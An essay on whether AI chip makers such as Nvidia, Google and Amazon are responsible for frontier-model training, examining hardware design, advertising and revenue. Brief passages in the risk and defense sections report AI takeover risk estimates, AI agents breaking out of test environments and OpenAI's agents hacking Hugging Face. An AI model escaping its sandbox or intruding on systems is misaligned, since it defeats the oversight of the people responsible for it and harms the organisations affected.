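# Purpose-Built AI Training Hardware and the General-Purpose Defense

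## What the hardware is and what the general-purpose defense says

The general-purpose defense is the claim that a supplier is not responsible for a harmful use of its product, because it made the product for many uses, most of them harmless. Makers of knives, rope and fertilizer can offer this defense, and the companies that sell AI chips do. Nvidia, the largest of these companies, began with graphics chips for video games. It and its rivals now design chips, networks and whole cabinets of equipment around the needs of large AI models, and sometimes name and advertise them for that work. How much this weakens the defense depends partly on what the hardware does and partly on what makes a supplier responsible for a harmful use.

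### The hardware

An accelerator is a chip that performs the same simple arithmetic operation on thousands of numbers at once. In exchange, it gives up some of an ordinary processor's flexibility to follow long and varied sequences of instructions. Two kinds dominate AI: the graphics processing unit (GPU), which descends from hardware for drawing images, and the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designed for neural networks. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter in the Google DeepMind online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025), describes the TPU as basically a core that specializes in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory.

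Matrix multiplication matters this much because it makes up nearly all of a neural network's computation. The network turns its input (a sentence, say) into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A typical layer computes each output as a weighted sum of all the inputs, multiplying each input by its own stored number and adding up the results. These stored numbers are the model's parameters. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, they form a matrix, which is a table of numbers, with 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns. Computing all the outputs means multiplying the inputs by this matrix, which takes about 67 million multiplications and as many additions for a single list of inputs. The steps between matrix multiplications take less computation. For example, replacing negative numbers with zero in this layer would involve only 16,384 numbers.

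Matrix multiplication also suits a chip unusually well. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows each takes roughly *n*³ multiplications but involves only about *n*² numbers, so the chip can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Engineers can therefore pack a chip with multipliers and expect them to stay in use, but this design makes the chip less flexible. ByteByteGo's engineering newsletter article *How Google’s Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) Works?* points out that a TPU's main multiplying circuit cannot render graphics or run a spreadsheet.

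Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training computes a model's parameters from data. The parameters start out more or less random. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error, works backward through the layers to find which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes all the changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to produce outputs. Both are mostly matrix multiplication, so the same chip can usually do both.

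Training and running a model do strain the chip differently. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and in the simplest kind of model, the chips must read every parameter from memory for each piece. For a model with 200 billion parameters spread over 32 TPUs of an older type, Austin and colleagues calculate that the reading alone takes about 10 milliseconds, however fast the multipliers are. When the chips serve many users together, they can use each read for all of them. On one Google chip, the v5e, the layer described above keeps the multipliers fully busy only when the chip processes more than about 270 lists of inputs together. Training easily exceeds that number because all its examples are available from the start.

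Chip designers distinguish between training and inference. *How to Think About TPUs* classes Google's v5e as an inference chip. It has one core and 16 gigabytes of fast memory, while its contemporary, the v5p, has two cores and 96 gigabytes. Google's direct links can connect up to 256 v5e chips, compared with 8,960 v5p chips. These limits don't prevent a customer from training a model on the v5e, but they make it harder to train a very large one.

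### Why frontier training needs so many chips

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and no single chip could train one in any useful time. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, puts the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A v5p does at best about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ a second. One of them would need some 35,000 years. To finish in 100 days would take about 126,000 of them, all running at full speed without a pause, which no real cluster achieves. (xAI used Nvidia's chips, and newer chips are several times faster, but the conclusion survives both corrections.)

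Waiting longer is not much of an alternative. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A developer that wants more computation therefore has to add chips. Memory is another reason to add chips. At two bytes each, 200 billion parameters occupy 400 gigabytes, so five v5p chips could barely store the model, even before counting the other numbers that training has to keep for every parameter.

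When a developer splits a model across chips, the chips have to exchange results at every step. If the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, adding chips brings little gain, so suppliers sell the links between chips (the interconnect) as well as the chips. Training systems have grown quickly. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* counts 800 GPUs for a system Google trained in 2016 and 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The largest data center known to Epoch AI, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Not all of that need go to one training run, but a site that size is built deliberately and with the supplier's knowledge.

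### The risk

Some researchers regard frontier training as a catastrophic risk. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in control and that people could no more stop them than an individual could stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks the odds are about even if development continues as fast as possible, and he said the risk for the next year alone looked more like 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Training is a particular worry because it rewards a model for high scores, and a model can score well without having the goals its developers intended, as Field (2026, *'Sock puppets'*) reports from the same lectures. Others disagree. Yann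 LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he blames recent incidents of AI agents breaking out of test environments on bad design of those environments (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He also dismissed an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, of a 10% to 20% chance of societal collapse as "not grounded on science". Hinton had himself called such figures a "wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*), but Huang's estimate of 0% is no better grounded.

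The general-purpose defense does not depend on who is right about the danger. A knife-maker can offer it while accepting that people get stabbed, and a chip supplier could accept everything Christiano says about the danger and still maintain that the responsibility lies with someone else.

### The defense, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The product has many uses, most of them harmless.
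2. The supplier did not design the product for the harmful use.
3. The user, not the supplier, chooses the use.
4. So the supplier is not responsible for the harmful use.

Premise 1 looks secure for most accelerators, and suppliers such as Nvidia mainly rely on it. Even AI companies use the same fleets for research, training and running finished models, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes. But "general-purpose" can mean different things. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a commentary against large-scale chip exports, calls AI chips general-purpose hardware "for training and running a wide range of models". In this sense the term means only that the chips work across many models, and a machine that can train any model may still be specialized for training.

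The claim about the user's choice (premise 3) also has support, some of it from outside the debate about chips. When OpenAI's AI agents hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management" (quoted by Forlini). That places responsibility with the company that ran the agents and does not mention its suppliers. AI Frontiers agrees that a seller has no control over its chips after the sale, but treats this as a reason to rent them out instead. A company that rents out chips in its own data center can vet its customers and watch for very large training runs. Premise 3 is therefore weaker for a cloud company than for a company that sells chips, and a seller that could have rented its chips out has chosen to give up control.

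Purpose-built hardware puts premise 2 in doubt. Austin and colleagues write that Google designed TPUs for machine learning and that GPUs "are rapidly changing to fill this niche as well". They add that hardware designers have to bet on what algorithms will look like two or three years later, when the first chips arrive. If so, an accelerator's design reflects its designers' forecast of how it will be used, and one can ask what use they had in mind.

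The answer depends largely on how one describes the harmful use. If it is "training a frontier model", a supplier may well have designed its product for that use. If it is "training a model that escapes human control", no supplier has designed anything for it, and premise 2 holds. Critics who think frontier training is itself reckless will favor the broader description, while suppliers will favor the narrower one. The suppliers have a point, because most products look sinister if their purpose can be defined by the worst result of using them.

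### Aim, knowledge and capability

Part of the difficulty is that "designed for" can mean that a supplier intends a use, knows the use will occur, or merely has a product capable of it. A knife maker, for example, can know that some of its knives will be used to injure people without intending that use.

Hardly anyone blames the maker of a kitchen knife when someone uses it to kill. The maker knows that a few out of millions of knives will be used in assaults, though not which ones. But it doesn't intend this, and its business would go on as before if nobody ever stabbed anyone.

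A flick knife has a blade that springs out of the handle at the press of a button. It cuts no deeper than a kitchen knife, and its maker may know nothing about any particular buyer. But the spring, which is no use for preparing food, is very useful to someone who wants to produce a blade suddenly in a fight. The design is therefore some evidence of an aim, though not conclusive evidence, since a person with one hand occupied might want the same button for an innocent reason.

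Suppose a customer walks into a kitchen shop, says he is going to stab his neighbor, and asks for a knife. The shopkeeper sells him an ordinary kitchen knife. She wants only the money and may hope he is joking. She doesn't intend for anyone to be hurt, but he has told her what the knife is for.

All three premises of the defense are true in this last case. The knife has many harmless uses, nobody designed it for stabbing, and the customer alone chose what to do with it. Yet most people would say that the shopkeeper shares responsibility. So the defense's conclusion follows only if we add that the supplier had no specific knowledge of the harmful use, or that such knowledge does not matter. It is hard to believe that the knowledge does not matter, and a company that sells tens of thousands of linked accelerators to a developer whose plans to train frontier models are public may have it. A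 lack of knowledge is more plausible when chips change hands several times. AI Frontiers cites reports that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024, and the makers of those chips may not have known where they went.

Nobody seriously disputes that accelerators can train large models. The disagreement is over whether a supplier's responsibility depends on its purpose or its knowledge. Suppliers argue that accelerators are programmable machines with many uses, so responsibility for a dangerous model belongs to whoever chose to train it. Critics reply that a company that designs and sells equipment for training large models has made that training its own purpose and shares responsibility for the results. A third view is that a supplier's responsibility depends on what it knows, what it can foresee and what it could prevent, rather than on what it designed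 the hardware to do.

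## The suppliers' case: a programmable platform with many uses

In May 2024 Nvidia sent a three-sentence reply to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, an organization that tracks companies' conduct on human rights. Nvidia (2024) described its products as "general purpose platforms intended for socially beneficial purposes". It added that it requires customers to obey US law, including export controls, and takes "appropriate action" when it discovers a customer violating its terms of use.

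In the first sentence, "general purpose" describes what people can do with the product, while "intended for socially beneficial purposes" describes Nvidia's aims. The second claim is slightly risky for a supplier to make, because if Nvidia's intentions count in its favor, evidence about those intentions can also count against it.

Nvidia's *Human Rights Policy* (2022) gives the argument more fully, and the Resource Centre was still quoting it as company policy in its *US corporate human rights index* (2025). Nvidia writes that it designs its GPUs to be programmable and general-purpose. It says it cannot vet every future use of a computer that contains them, because the owner can reprogram the computer, and that it cannot monitor what its chips do in the field. This is a better argument than the 2024 reply because it offers a reason. A supplier can hardly have chosen a use that it could not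 know about when it made the sale.

Under the policy, a team at Nvidia checks whether new products could be used in human rights abuses and recommends ways to reduce the risk. Nvidia also promises to restrict or stop sales to a business partner if it learns of a concern that the partner is using its products in connection with such abuses. So Nvidia accepts that what it foresees or learns can oblige it to act, even though its product is general-purpose.

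The point about monitoring is also plainly true of a graphics card bought in a shop, but it fits AI labs much less well. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's then chief executive said that the number of engineers Nvidia had assigned to AI labs was "insane". These engineers help the labs make their software run faster on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia may not know what every model will do, but it knows that these customers are building large models.

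### Accelerated computing and CUDA

Huang made the suppliers' case at greater length in the same interview. Patel said that two of the three best models at the time, Claude and Gemini, were arguably trained on Google's TPUs. Huang answered that Nvidia builds "accelerated computing, not a tensor processing unit". Scientists use its chips to simulate molecules and fluids and to study particle physics, companies use them to process data, and AI is another use. Later, when Patel suggested that chips able to train a model for cyberattacks enable a kind of weapon, Huang said one might as well say the same of memory chips or electricity.

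His contrast with the TPU gives Nvidia a stronger version of the defense than Google has. Google can say that its TPUs run many kinds of neural network, most of them harmless, but it would find it harder to say that TPUs are meant for more than neural networks.

Nvidia's case depends on CUDA, the software platform through which programmers write their own code for its GPUs. CUDA was 20 years old in 2026. Huang said in his March keynote that hundreds of millions of GPUs and computing systems now run it (Nvidia, 2026).

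In rough outline, a CUDA programmer writes a short program that handles one item of data, then tells the GPU how many items there are. The GPU starts one copy of the program, called a thread, for each item. It runs the threads in groups of 32, and all the threads in a group carry out the same instruction at the same moment, each on its own data. One set of control circuits can therefore direct 32 calculations, which leaves more of the chip free for arithmetic.

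Suppose a physicist wants to know how heat spreads through a metal plate. She divides the plate into a million small squares and writes one rule that computes each square's next temperature from its present temperature and those of its neighbors. The GPU applies that rule to every square, again and again. A chemist simulating a protein can assign each atom to a thread, which adds up the forces from nearby atoms and moves the atom a tiny distance. In a neural network, a thread can compute one output of a layer. These problems come from different fields, but they all repeat a calculation many times on different numbers, and a GPU can do that without any change to its circuits.

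Not every program has this form. If the threads in a group take different branches of the program, the GPU runs the branches one after another, and some threads wait. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous one gains little from thousands of threads. Even suitable problems usually need new code. Huang said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that algorithms written for ordinary processors don't work well on GPUs, so Nvidia had to rewrite them. He said the rewritten algorithms run at 10, 50 or 100 times the speed.

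Nvidia packages much of this rewritten code in libraries, which are collections of ready-made routines. It has about a thousand of them, including libraries for genomics, the optical calculations that chip factories need, business data and neural networks.

The history of deep learning is probably the best evidence for the defense. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image-recognition network on Nvidia gaming cards, and its success set off the modern growth of AI. In the keynote, Huang says such researchers discovered that a GPU could speed up their work. Nvidia had made the cards programmable and intended them for games, and outsiders found the use that now dominates its business, so nobody could sensibly have blamed Nvidia in 2012 for designing a machine to train frontier models.

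### Particle collisions and climate

The scientific uses are real, and some are large. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, bunches of protons cross inside the LHCb detector 40 million times a second. The physicists cannot keep all the data, so they must quickly decide which collisions to examine further. In earlier runs, dedicated electronics cut the 40 million crossings a second to one million, using readings from only some parts of the detector. *The LHCb Experiment* (2026) describes how the physicists then removed that stage. GPUs now reconstruct the paths of particles at the full rate and select the collisions to keep. The data arrive at 32 terabits (about four terabytes) a second, according to *A converged architecture for processing 32 Tbps of physics data in real-time* (2026).

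The physicists rewrote this first stage of their software from scratch for GPUs because GPUs gave the same performance for less money and energy, according to *Computing and software for LHCb Upgrade II* (2025). A second, more thorough stage still runs on ordinary processors. LHCb compared the options for a particular job and took the cheaper one, as one would expect the buyer of a general-purpose tool to do.

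However, *A Downstream and vertexing algorithm for Long Lived Particles (LLP) selection* (2025) specifies that the GPUs are Nvidia A5000s, which are graphics cards for workstations. LHCb's experience shows that CUDA is useful well outside AI, but it is weak evidence about the much larger machines that developers use to train frontier models.

Climate science supplies a closer match. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) describes running a climate model named ICON on Nvidia's GH200, which joins an ordinary processor to a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The model ran on two supercomputers, Alps in Switzerland, which has 10,752 GH200s, and JUPITER in Germany, which has 23,536. Such a model divides the globe into cells and computes, step by step, how air, water and energy move between them. Smaller cells capture more of the weather but need far more computation.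 The paper also describes a plan to use the same setup to simulate 13 months of the whole Earth system with cells about 1.25 kilometers across.

JUPITER therefore has more of these chips than the 16,384 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and a fast network connects them. ICON was also one of the applications that guided JUPITER's design. Anyone who argues that a huge cluster of linked AI chips must exist for AI has to account for JUPITER.

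Still, a supercomputer and the chips inside it can have different purposes. Nvidia designed the GH200, and JUPITER's planners chose it from what was on the market. The two supercomputers together also have only about 5% of the computing power of Amazon's site at New Carlisle, if each GH200 counts as one H100.

Huang's data processing example also has some support, though it comes from Nvidia. The food company Nestlé keeps a database of its orders and deliveries in 185 countries. Nvidia reports in the keynote that its GPUs refresh this database five times as fast as ordinary processors, at 83% lower cost.

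### The argument from new algorithms

Patel objected to Huang that AI researchers had described AI to him as very predictable matrix multiplications, repeated over and over. A GPU uses part of its area for circuits that schedule and switch between threads, which a TPU doesn't need. To Patel, the GPU's flexibility seemed wasteful if the growth is in AI.

Huang replied that matrix multiplication is an important part of AI but not the only part. Researchers keep changing the rest. They invent new forms of attention, the step in which a language model calculates how relevant earlier words are to the next one. They also combine models that generate output one piece at a time with diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually refine the whole output. Programmers can try a new algorithm on a flexible chip the same week someone thinks of it, but engineers can't build a fixed circuit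 for it in advance.

He also argued that most progress now comes from such ideas. By his account, transistors improved by about 75% between Nvidia's Hopper chips and the Blackwell chips that followed about three years later, but energy efficiency improved 50-fold. He attributed the difference to changes in algorithms, software and the way chips work together. One example is the mixture-of-experts model, which can spread its parameters over many chips and uses only some of them for each piece of text.

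This is a good argument for making AI chips programmable, but a very weak defense against responsibility for frontier training, because all of Huang's examples here are AI algorithms. Programmability can itself be a feature for frontier AI, since a lab that wants to invent better models has a strong reason to buy a programmable chip, and Nvidia has a strong reason to design one for it.

### Two senses of "general-purpose"

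Huang himself often contrasts Nvidia's products with "general-purpose" computing. In the March 2026 keynote he said that the phrase "accelerated computing" is missing a word, and that Nvidia really does "application or domain specific acceleration". A machine that runs everything faster is a CPU, the central processor of an ordinary computer, and he thinks that approach has reached its limits. Just after the keynote, he told Stratechery that relying on general-purpose computing and adding more transistors was "so dead". In April he told Patel that Nvidia's architectures are "not as general purpose as a CPU". He compared the CPU to a Cadillac, which anyone can drive, and the GPU to a Formula 1 car.

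Huang's point that a GPU is not general-purpose need not contradict his company's policy, because the term has two senses. A machine can be general-purpose because it runs any program reasonably well, which a CPU does and a GPU does not. A product can also be general-purpose because its maker did not aim it at one use. The defense needs this second sense.

Being programmable and being designed for many uses are separate properties. Rope is made for many uses but runs no programs. A games console is a complete computer that a determined owner could use for physics, but its maker designed it for games. Nvidia's policy calls its GPUs "programmable and general purpose", but the fact that they are programmable does not show that they were designed for many uses. Showing that Nvidia did not aim its chips at AI would require evidence of the company's intentions.

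Nvidia's libraries are evidence of that kind, but they only partly support the defense. They show that Nvidia has many uses in mind, including genomics and fluid dynamics, and that neural networks are one of them. Huang calls the neural network library one of the most important Nvidia ever created, and he says Nvidia recently extended CUDA to help people program its matrix units. He also told Patel that Nvidia had built CUDA to be "a fantastic tensor processing unit as well".

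A Swiss Army knife is a better comparison than rope. Its maker designed each tool for a purpose, and the corkscrew is still for opening wine even though the knife also has scissors. Similarly, a chip can be designed for both molecular dynamics and large-scale AI training. Critics of the general-purpose defense need only show that AI is one of the purposes of Nvidia's chips, so showing that the chips have other purposes doesn't refute them.

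### The revenue objection

Patel had a blunter objection to Huang's list of scientific uses: "you're not making $60 billion a quarter from pharma and quantum." His figure was about right, since Nvidia reported $62.3 billion in data center revenue for the last quarter before the interview. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. Blackwood (2026) calculates that share as about 93% in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*.

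However, Nvidia's data center revenue includes sales for climate supercomputers as well as for chatbot companies' clusters. Nvidia divides this revenue by type of customer, with the public clouds and the largest internet companies in one group and everyone else in another. It does not report training and inference separately, as Blackwood points out, so nobody outside the company can work out from its accounts how much it earns from frontier training.

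But science probably accounts for little of the revenue. Nvidia attributes its growth to demand for AI training and inference, and it describes the second group of customers as running "AI purpose-built data centers and AI factories". Even games, its original business, brought in only $16 billion of its $215.9 billion in revenue in fiscal 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*.

Huang told Patel that Nvidia's customers are more varied than they look. Five giant cloud companies account for about 60% of its sales, but they rent out most of those chips to others, including many of the tens of thousands of AI companies. The remaining 40%, he said in the keynote, goes to national and regional clouds, factories, robots, supercomputers and much else. He summed this up as "the diversity of AI". As that phrase implies, Nvidia has many kinds of customer, but most of them seem to want its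 chips for AI.

Whether this bears on design purpose depends on timing. A company might design a truck for farmers, builders and furniture movers, then find that mining companies buy nine out of ten. Those sales aren't evidence of what the designers intended, because they came after the design. But when the company designs its next model, it knows who its buyers are. If the new truck has a bed that fits standard ore containers, it would be odd for the company to keep saying that it makes trucks for everyone and that its sales to miners are incidental.

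The gaming cards of 2012 were like the first truck, while Nvidia's recent machines look much more like the second. Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin system in the autumn of 2026. Austin and colleagues observe that hardware designers work two or three years ahead, so Nvidia probably made the main decisions about Vera Rubin in 2023 or 2024. By the spring of 2024, data centers already supplied 87% of Nvidia's revenue.

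Huang's own account supports this reading. In the keynote he says that Nvidia "completely re-architected" its system to excel at inference while the previous generation was still selling well, going from groups of eight closely linked GPUs to groups of 72. When Patel asked why Nvidia did not pursue several different chip designs, Huang said it might add other kinds of accelerator if the workload changed, depending on "the shape of the market". Nvidia had just done this by bringing in technology from Groq, a maker of chips for quick inference, because some customers had begun to pay extra for faster answers from AI models.

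These examples count against the idea that Nvidia designs its data center systems with no particular use in mind, but they are weaker evidence that the use is frontier training. Huang said in March that AI was "way past training" and that demand now came from inference. If he is right, a critic who infers from the revenue that Nvidia designs its machines mainly for training could be wrong about which kind of AI work buyers want. Revenue is indirect evidence at best. We can infer from it which customers a sensible designer would try to please, but we have to look at the hardware to find out what the designer did.

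At the end of the interview, Patel asked what Nvidia would be doing if deep learning had never taken off. "Accelerated computing, the same thing we've been doing all along," Huang said, and he thought the company would still be "very, very large". He may well be right. Nvidia earned about $22 billion outside data centers in fiscal 2026, and scientists would have wanted fast chips anyway. But Nvidia probably wouldn't have built the same machines without AI customers. It would have had little reason to take what Huang called "a giant bet" on a rack of 72 GPUs for running large language models.

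## The critics' case: chips designed and sold for training large models

Besides revenue, critics of the general-purpose defense can cite what suppliers build, whom they design it with and how they sell it. A supplier that makes a chip worse at some jobs to make it better at training large models presumably wants customers to train large models. If it also designs the chip with a company that trains frontier models, it almost certainly knows what the chip is for. If it then advertises the chip for frontier training, it has made that purpose public. Critics can conclude that the supplier has made frontier training one of its own purposes and shares responsibility for the results.

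No critic seems to have published this exact argument. Dwarkesh Patel came close to the point about trade-offs when he told Jensen Huang that a GPU's flexibility looked wasteful for AI, but he was asking whether Nvidia had built the right product, not whether it was to blame for anything. The evidence about joint design and advertising comes mostly from the suppliers, who present both as selling points. This section reconstructs how a critic would argue from that evidence to the suppliers' responsibility.

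### Google's TPU 8t and TPU 8i

The best example is a pair of chips Google announced on April 22, 2026. The TPU 8t is for training, and the TPU 8i is mainly for inference. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) write in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that no earlier generation of TPUs had included two distinct chips.

Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the 8t "is built to reduce the frontier model development cycle from months to weeks". Google links the chips in groups of 9,600, called superpods. A superpod shares two petabytes of fast memory and can perform 121 exaflops, or 1.21 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, one superpod would take about 48 days to do the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. A real run would take longer, because the figure assumes that every chip runs at full speed on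 four-bit numbers, which are too imprecise for some steps.

Google also sells much larger systems. Its new Virgo network can connect 134,000 of these chips in one data center, and its software can spread a single training job across more than a million chips at several sites.

"Months to weeks" probably overstates the saving. Vahdat says that an 8t superpod has nearly three times the computing power of one from the previous generation, Ironwood. But that compares the 8t's speed on four-bit numbers with Ironwood's 42.5 exaflops on eight-bit numbers. The 8t is the first TPU with circuits for four-bit numbers, which double its speed. On eight-bit numbers, its superpod would reach about 60 exaflops, or 1.4 times as much as Ironwood. Much of the promised saving would have to come from four-bit arithmetic and from using more chips. Google could still have designed the 8t to speed up the training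 of large models, even if it exaggerated how well the chip does so.

Vahdat writes in the announcement that Google derived Virgo's bandwidth targets from "the parallelism requirements of trillion-parameter training". By this account, the engineers started from the traffic between chips that such training would produce and set the network's speed to match. This is better evidence than "months to weeks" because it describes how Google chose a number in the design, not just what customers might gain.

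Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give the specifications of both chips and name a primary workload for each.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Primary workload | Large-scale pre-training | Sampling, serving and reasoning |
| Largest directly linked group | 9,600 chips | Up to 1,152 chips (1,024 active) |
| Network layout | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Peak speed on four-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
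| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of that memory | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large amount of text or other data. Post-training then adjusts the model's behavior, often by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts. Generating those attempts takes a lot of inference, and Google recommends the 8i for post-training. Critics who worry about frontier models therefore can't treat the 8i as harmless either.

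### What the training chip gives up

The 8t does arithmetic a quarter faster than the 8i, while the 8i has a third more memory and reads it a third faster. The 8t can perform about 1,900 four-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and the 8i can perform about 1,200. Pre-training can make full use of the 8t's extra multipliers, but generating answers for a few users cannot.

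The networks differ more. The 8t uses a torus, a grid in which each chip links directly only to its neighbors and the last chip in each row links back to the first. This suits pre-training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors. But in a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip takes 16 hops (four, four and eight along the three directions). In the 8i's Boardfly layout, chips form small, fully connected groups with long links between the groups, and no message needs more than seven hops. Vahdat told ITPro (*Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, 2026) that Google's usual way of connecting chips had supported throughput rather than quick responses. Google kept that layout for the 8t and accepted slower messages between distant chips.

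At Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, Google's engineers said they wanted separate chips for training and inference because circuits that a job leaves idle still take up area and part of the power budget, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*. Google Cloud likewise tells prospective buyers that "you cannot rely on one-size-fits-all hardware" and describes the new systems as "purpose-built for frontier-model training and real-time reasoning". These statements would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the 8t has no particular purpose.

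But the 8t is less specialized for training than the advertising implies. ServeTheHome reports that its layout is very similar to past designs, with only a few training-specific features changed. Vahdat writes that "both chips can run various workloads" and that specialization makes them more efficient. Gupta and Mugazambi list an "LLM Decoder Engine" among the 8t's special features. Decoding is the step in which a language model generates its output, so Google's engineers seem to have designed the training chip with some inference in mind.

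In November 2026 Google created a bigger problem for critics when it announced the TPU 8tx, a chip for confidential inference, in which the hardware keeps a customer's data and model isolated while the model runs. It is intended for governments and regulated companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t. Google replaced its own host processors with AMD's and the torus with a Boardfly network. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8tx as "also great for small-scale training". Seven months after offering this silicon for large-scale pre-training, Google was also offering it for inference.

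Critics can answer that the 8t is a machine for frontier training because of the system around the chip, and that the 8tx shows only that the chip was the wrong thing to examine. That system has 9,600 chips in a superpod and a network for 134,000. Few jobs need nearly that many chips at once. Even JUPITER, one of the largest scientific machines in the world, has only about 24,000 accelerators, and researchers in many fields share them.

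This answer is right about the engineering, but it narrows the critics' case. Google can divide a superpod into slices of any size, and a customer who rents a small slice may never do anything close to frontier training. The evidence of purpose is much stronger when Google supplies a whole cluster for one training job than when a university rents 64 chips.

### Designing chips with the companies that train models

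Vahdat writes that Google designed both chips "in partnership with Google DeepMind", the division that develops its Gemini models. The partnership seems to have affected some of the chips' specifications. For example, Google sized the 8i's on-chip memory to hold the working data that a reasoning model stores about the text so far. Dotson (2026) reports in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that Google later developed the TPU 8i Max, which puts two 8i chips in one package, alongside its work on letting Gemini consider more text at once.

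Joint design is good evidence that Google knew how its chips would be used. Chip designers have to forecast what models will need, and DeepMind's researchers are the people planning those models. Google can't claim that it sold a programmable machine without expecting someone to train a trillion-parameter model on it.

However, Google is an awkward example for critics, because it trains frontier models itself. If Gemini causes a disaster, Google is responsible as its developer, regardless of what the chips were designed for. The general-purpose defense is that the user chooses how to use the chips, and here the user is Google. Design purpose matters only when Google supplies TPUs to someone else.

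Vahdat (2026) says in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google first designed TPUs for internal needs such as voice recognition and translation, and that they now have nearly 100 customers, including frontier labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Citadel Securities uses them for financial research. The energy company Axia Energia uses them for weather models that help it predict power outages, according to Converge Digest's *Google unveils 8th gen TPUs, AI Hypercomputer with million scale clusters*. DeepMind's part in the design reflects what Google wanted for its own use, so it is poor evidence that Google wants customers such as Axia Energia to train frontier models.

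Vahdat titled one section of his April announcement "Co-designed for Gemini, open for everyone". Some customers will use the chips for other purposes, but if a frontier lab rents a large cluster of 8t chips to train its own model, Google can hardly say that it never designed them for that use.

Amazon's work with Anthropic tests the argument in a case where the supplier and the lab are separate companies. Anthropic said in November 2024 that it was working with Amazon's chip designers on future generations of Amazon's Trainium chips. Because Anthropic trains frontier models, this is closer to the evidence critics need than anything in Google's record. But joint design can also serve other uses. In December 2026 Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, a system for fast inference that it had designed together with its own Ergo model, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). Interpreting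 a partnership requires knowing what the partner asked for, and suppliers rarely publish that in as much detail as Google did for Virgo.

### What the suppliers advertise

Amazon announced Trainium in December 2020. The name clearly refers to training, especially since Amazon already had a chip called Inferentia. Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, said the company wanted better value in machine learning training and would therefore have to invest in its own chips, according to VentureBeat's *Amazon debuts Trainium, a custom chip for machine learning training workloads*.

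That shows a purpose of training models, but not frontier models in particular. At the same event Amazon announced that it would offer Intel's Gaudi accelerators, which Intel's *AWS leverages Habana Gaudi AI processors* (2020) described as "specifically designed for training deep learning models". Intel's examples included detecting objects in images and recommending products, and few people would hold a supplier responsible for a catastrophe because it had supported uses like these.

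Amazon's later advertising is more useful to critics. *AWS Graviton4 is the most powerful and energy-efficient AWS processor to date* (2023) promoted Trainium2 for training foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. When the chip went on sale a year later, *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024) promised speed for "the world's largest models" in inference as well as training. *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) promoted Trainium3 for both uses and named Anthropic among the customers.

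Nvidia has advertised its data center products for training, inference and science together. Its product page for the H100, announced in 2022, compared the chip with its predecessor on all three. The page for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs announced in 2024, put large language models first. Amazon now rents out the next generation, Vera Rubin. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) covers the keynote in which Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, gave the inference gain before the training gain.

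| Product | Year | Claim | Source |
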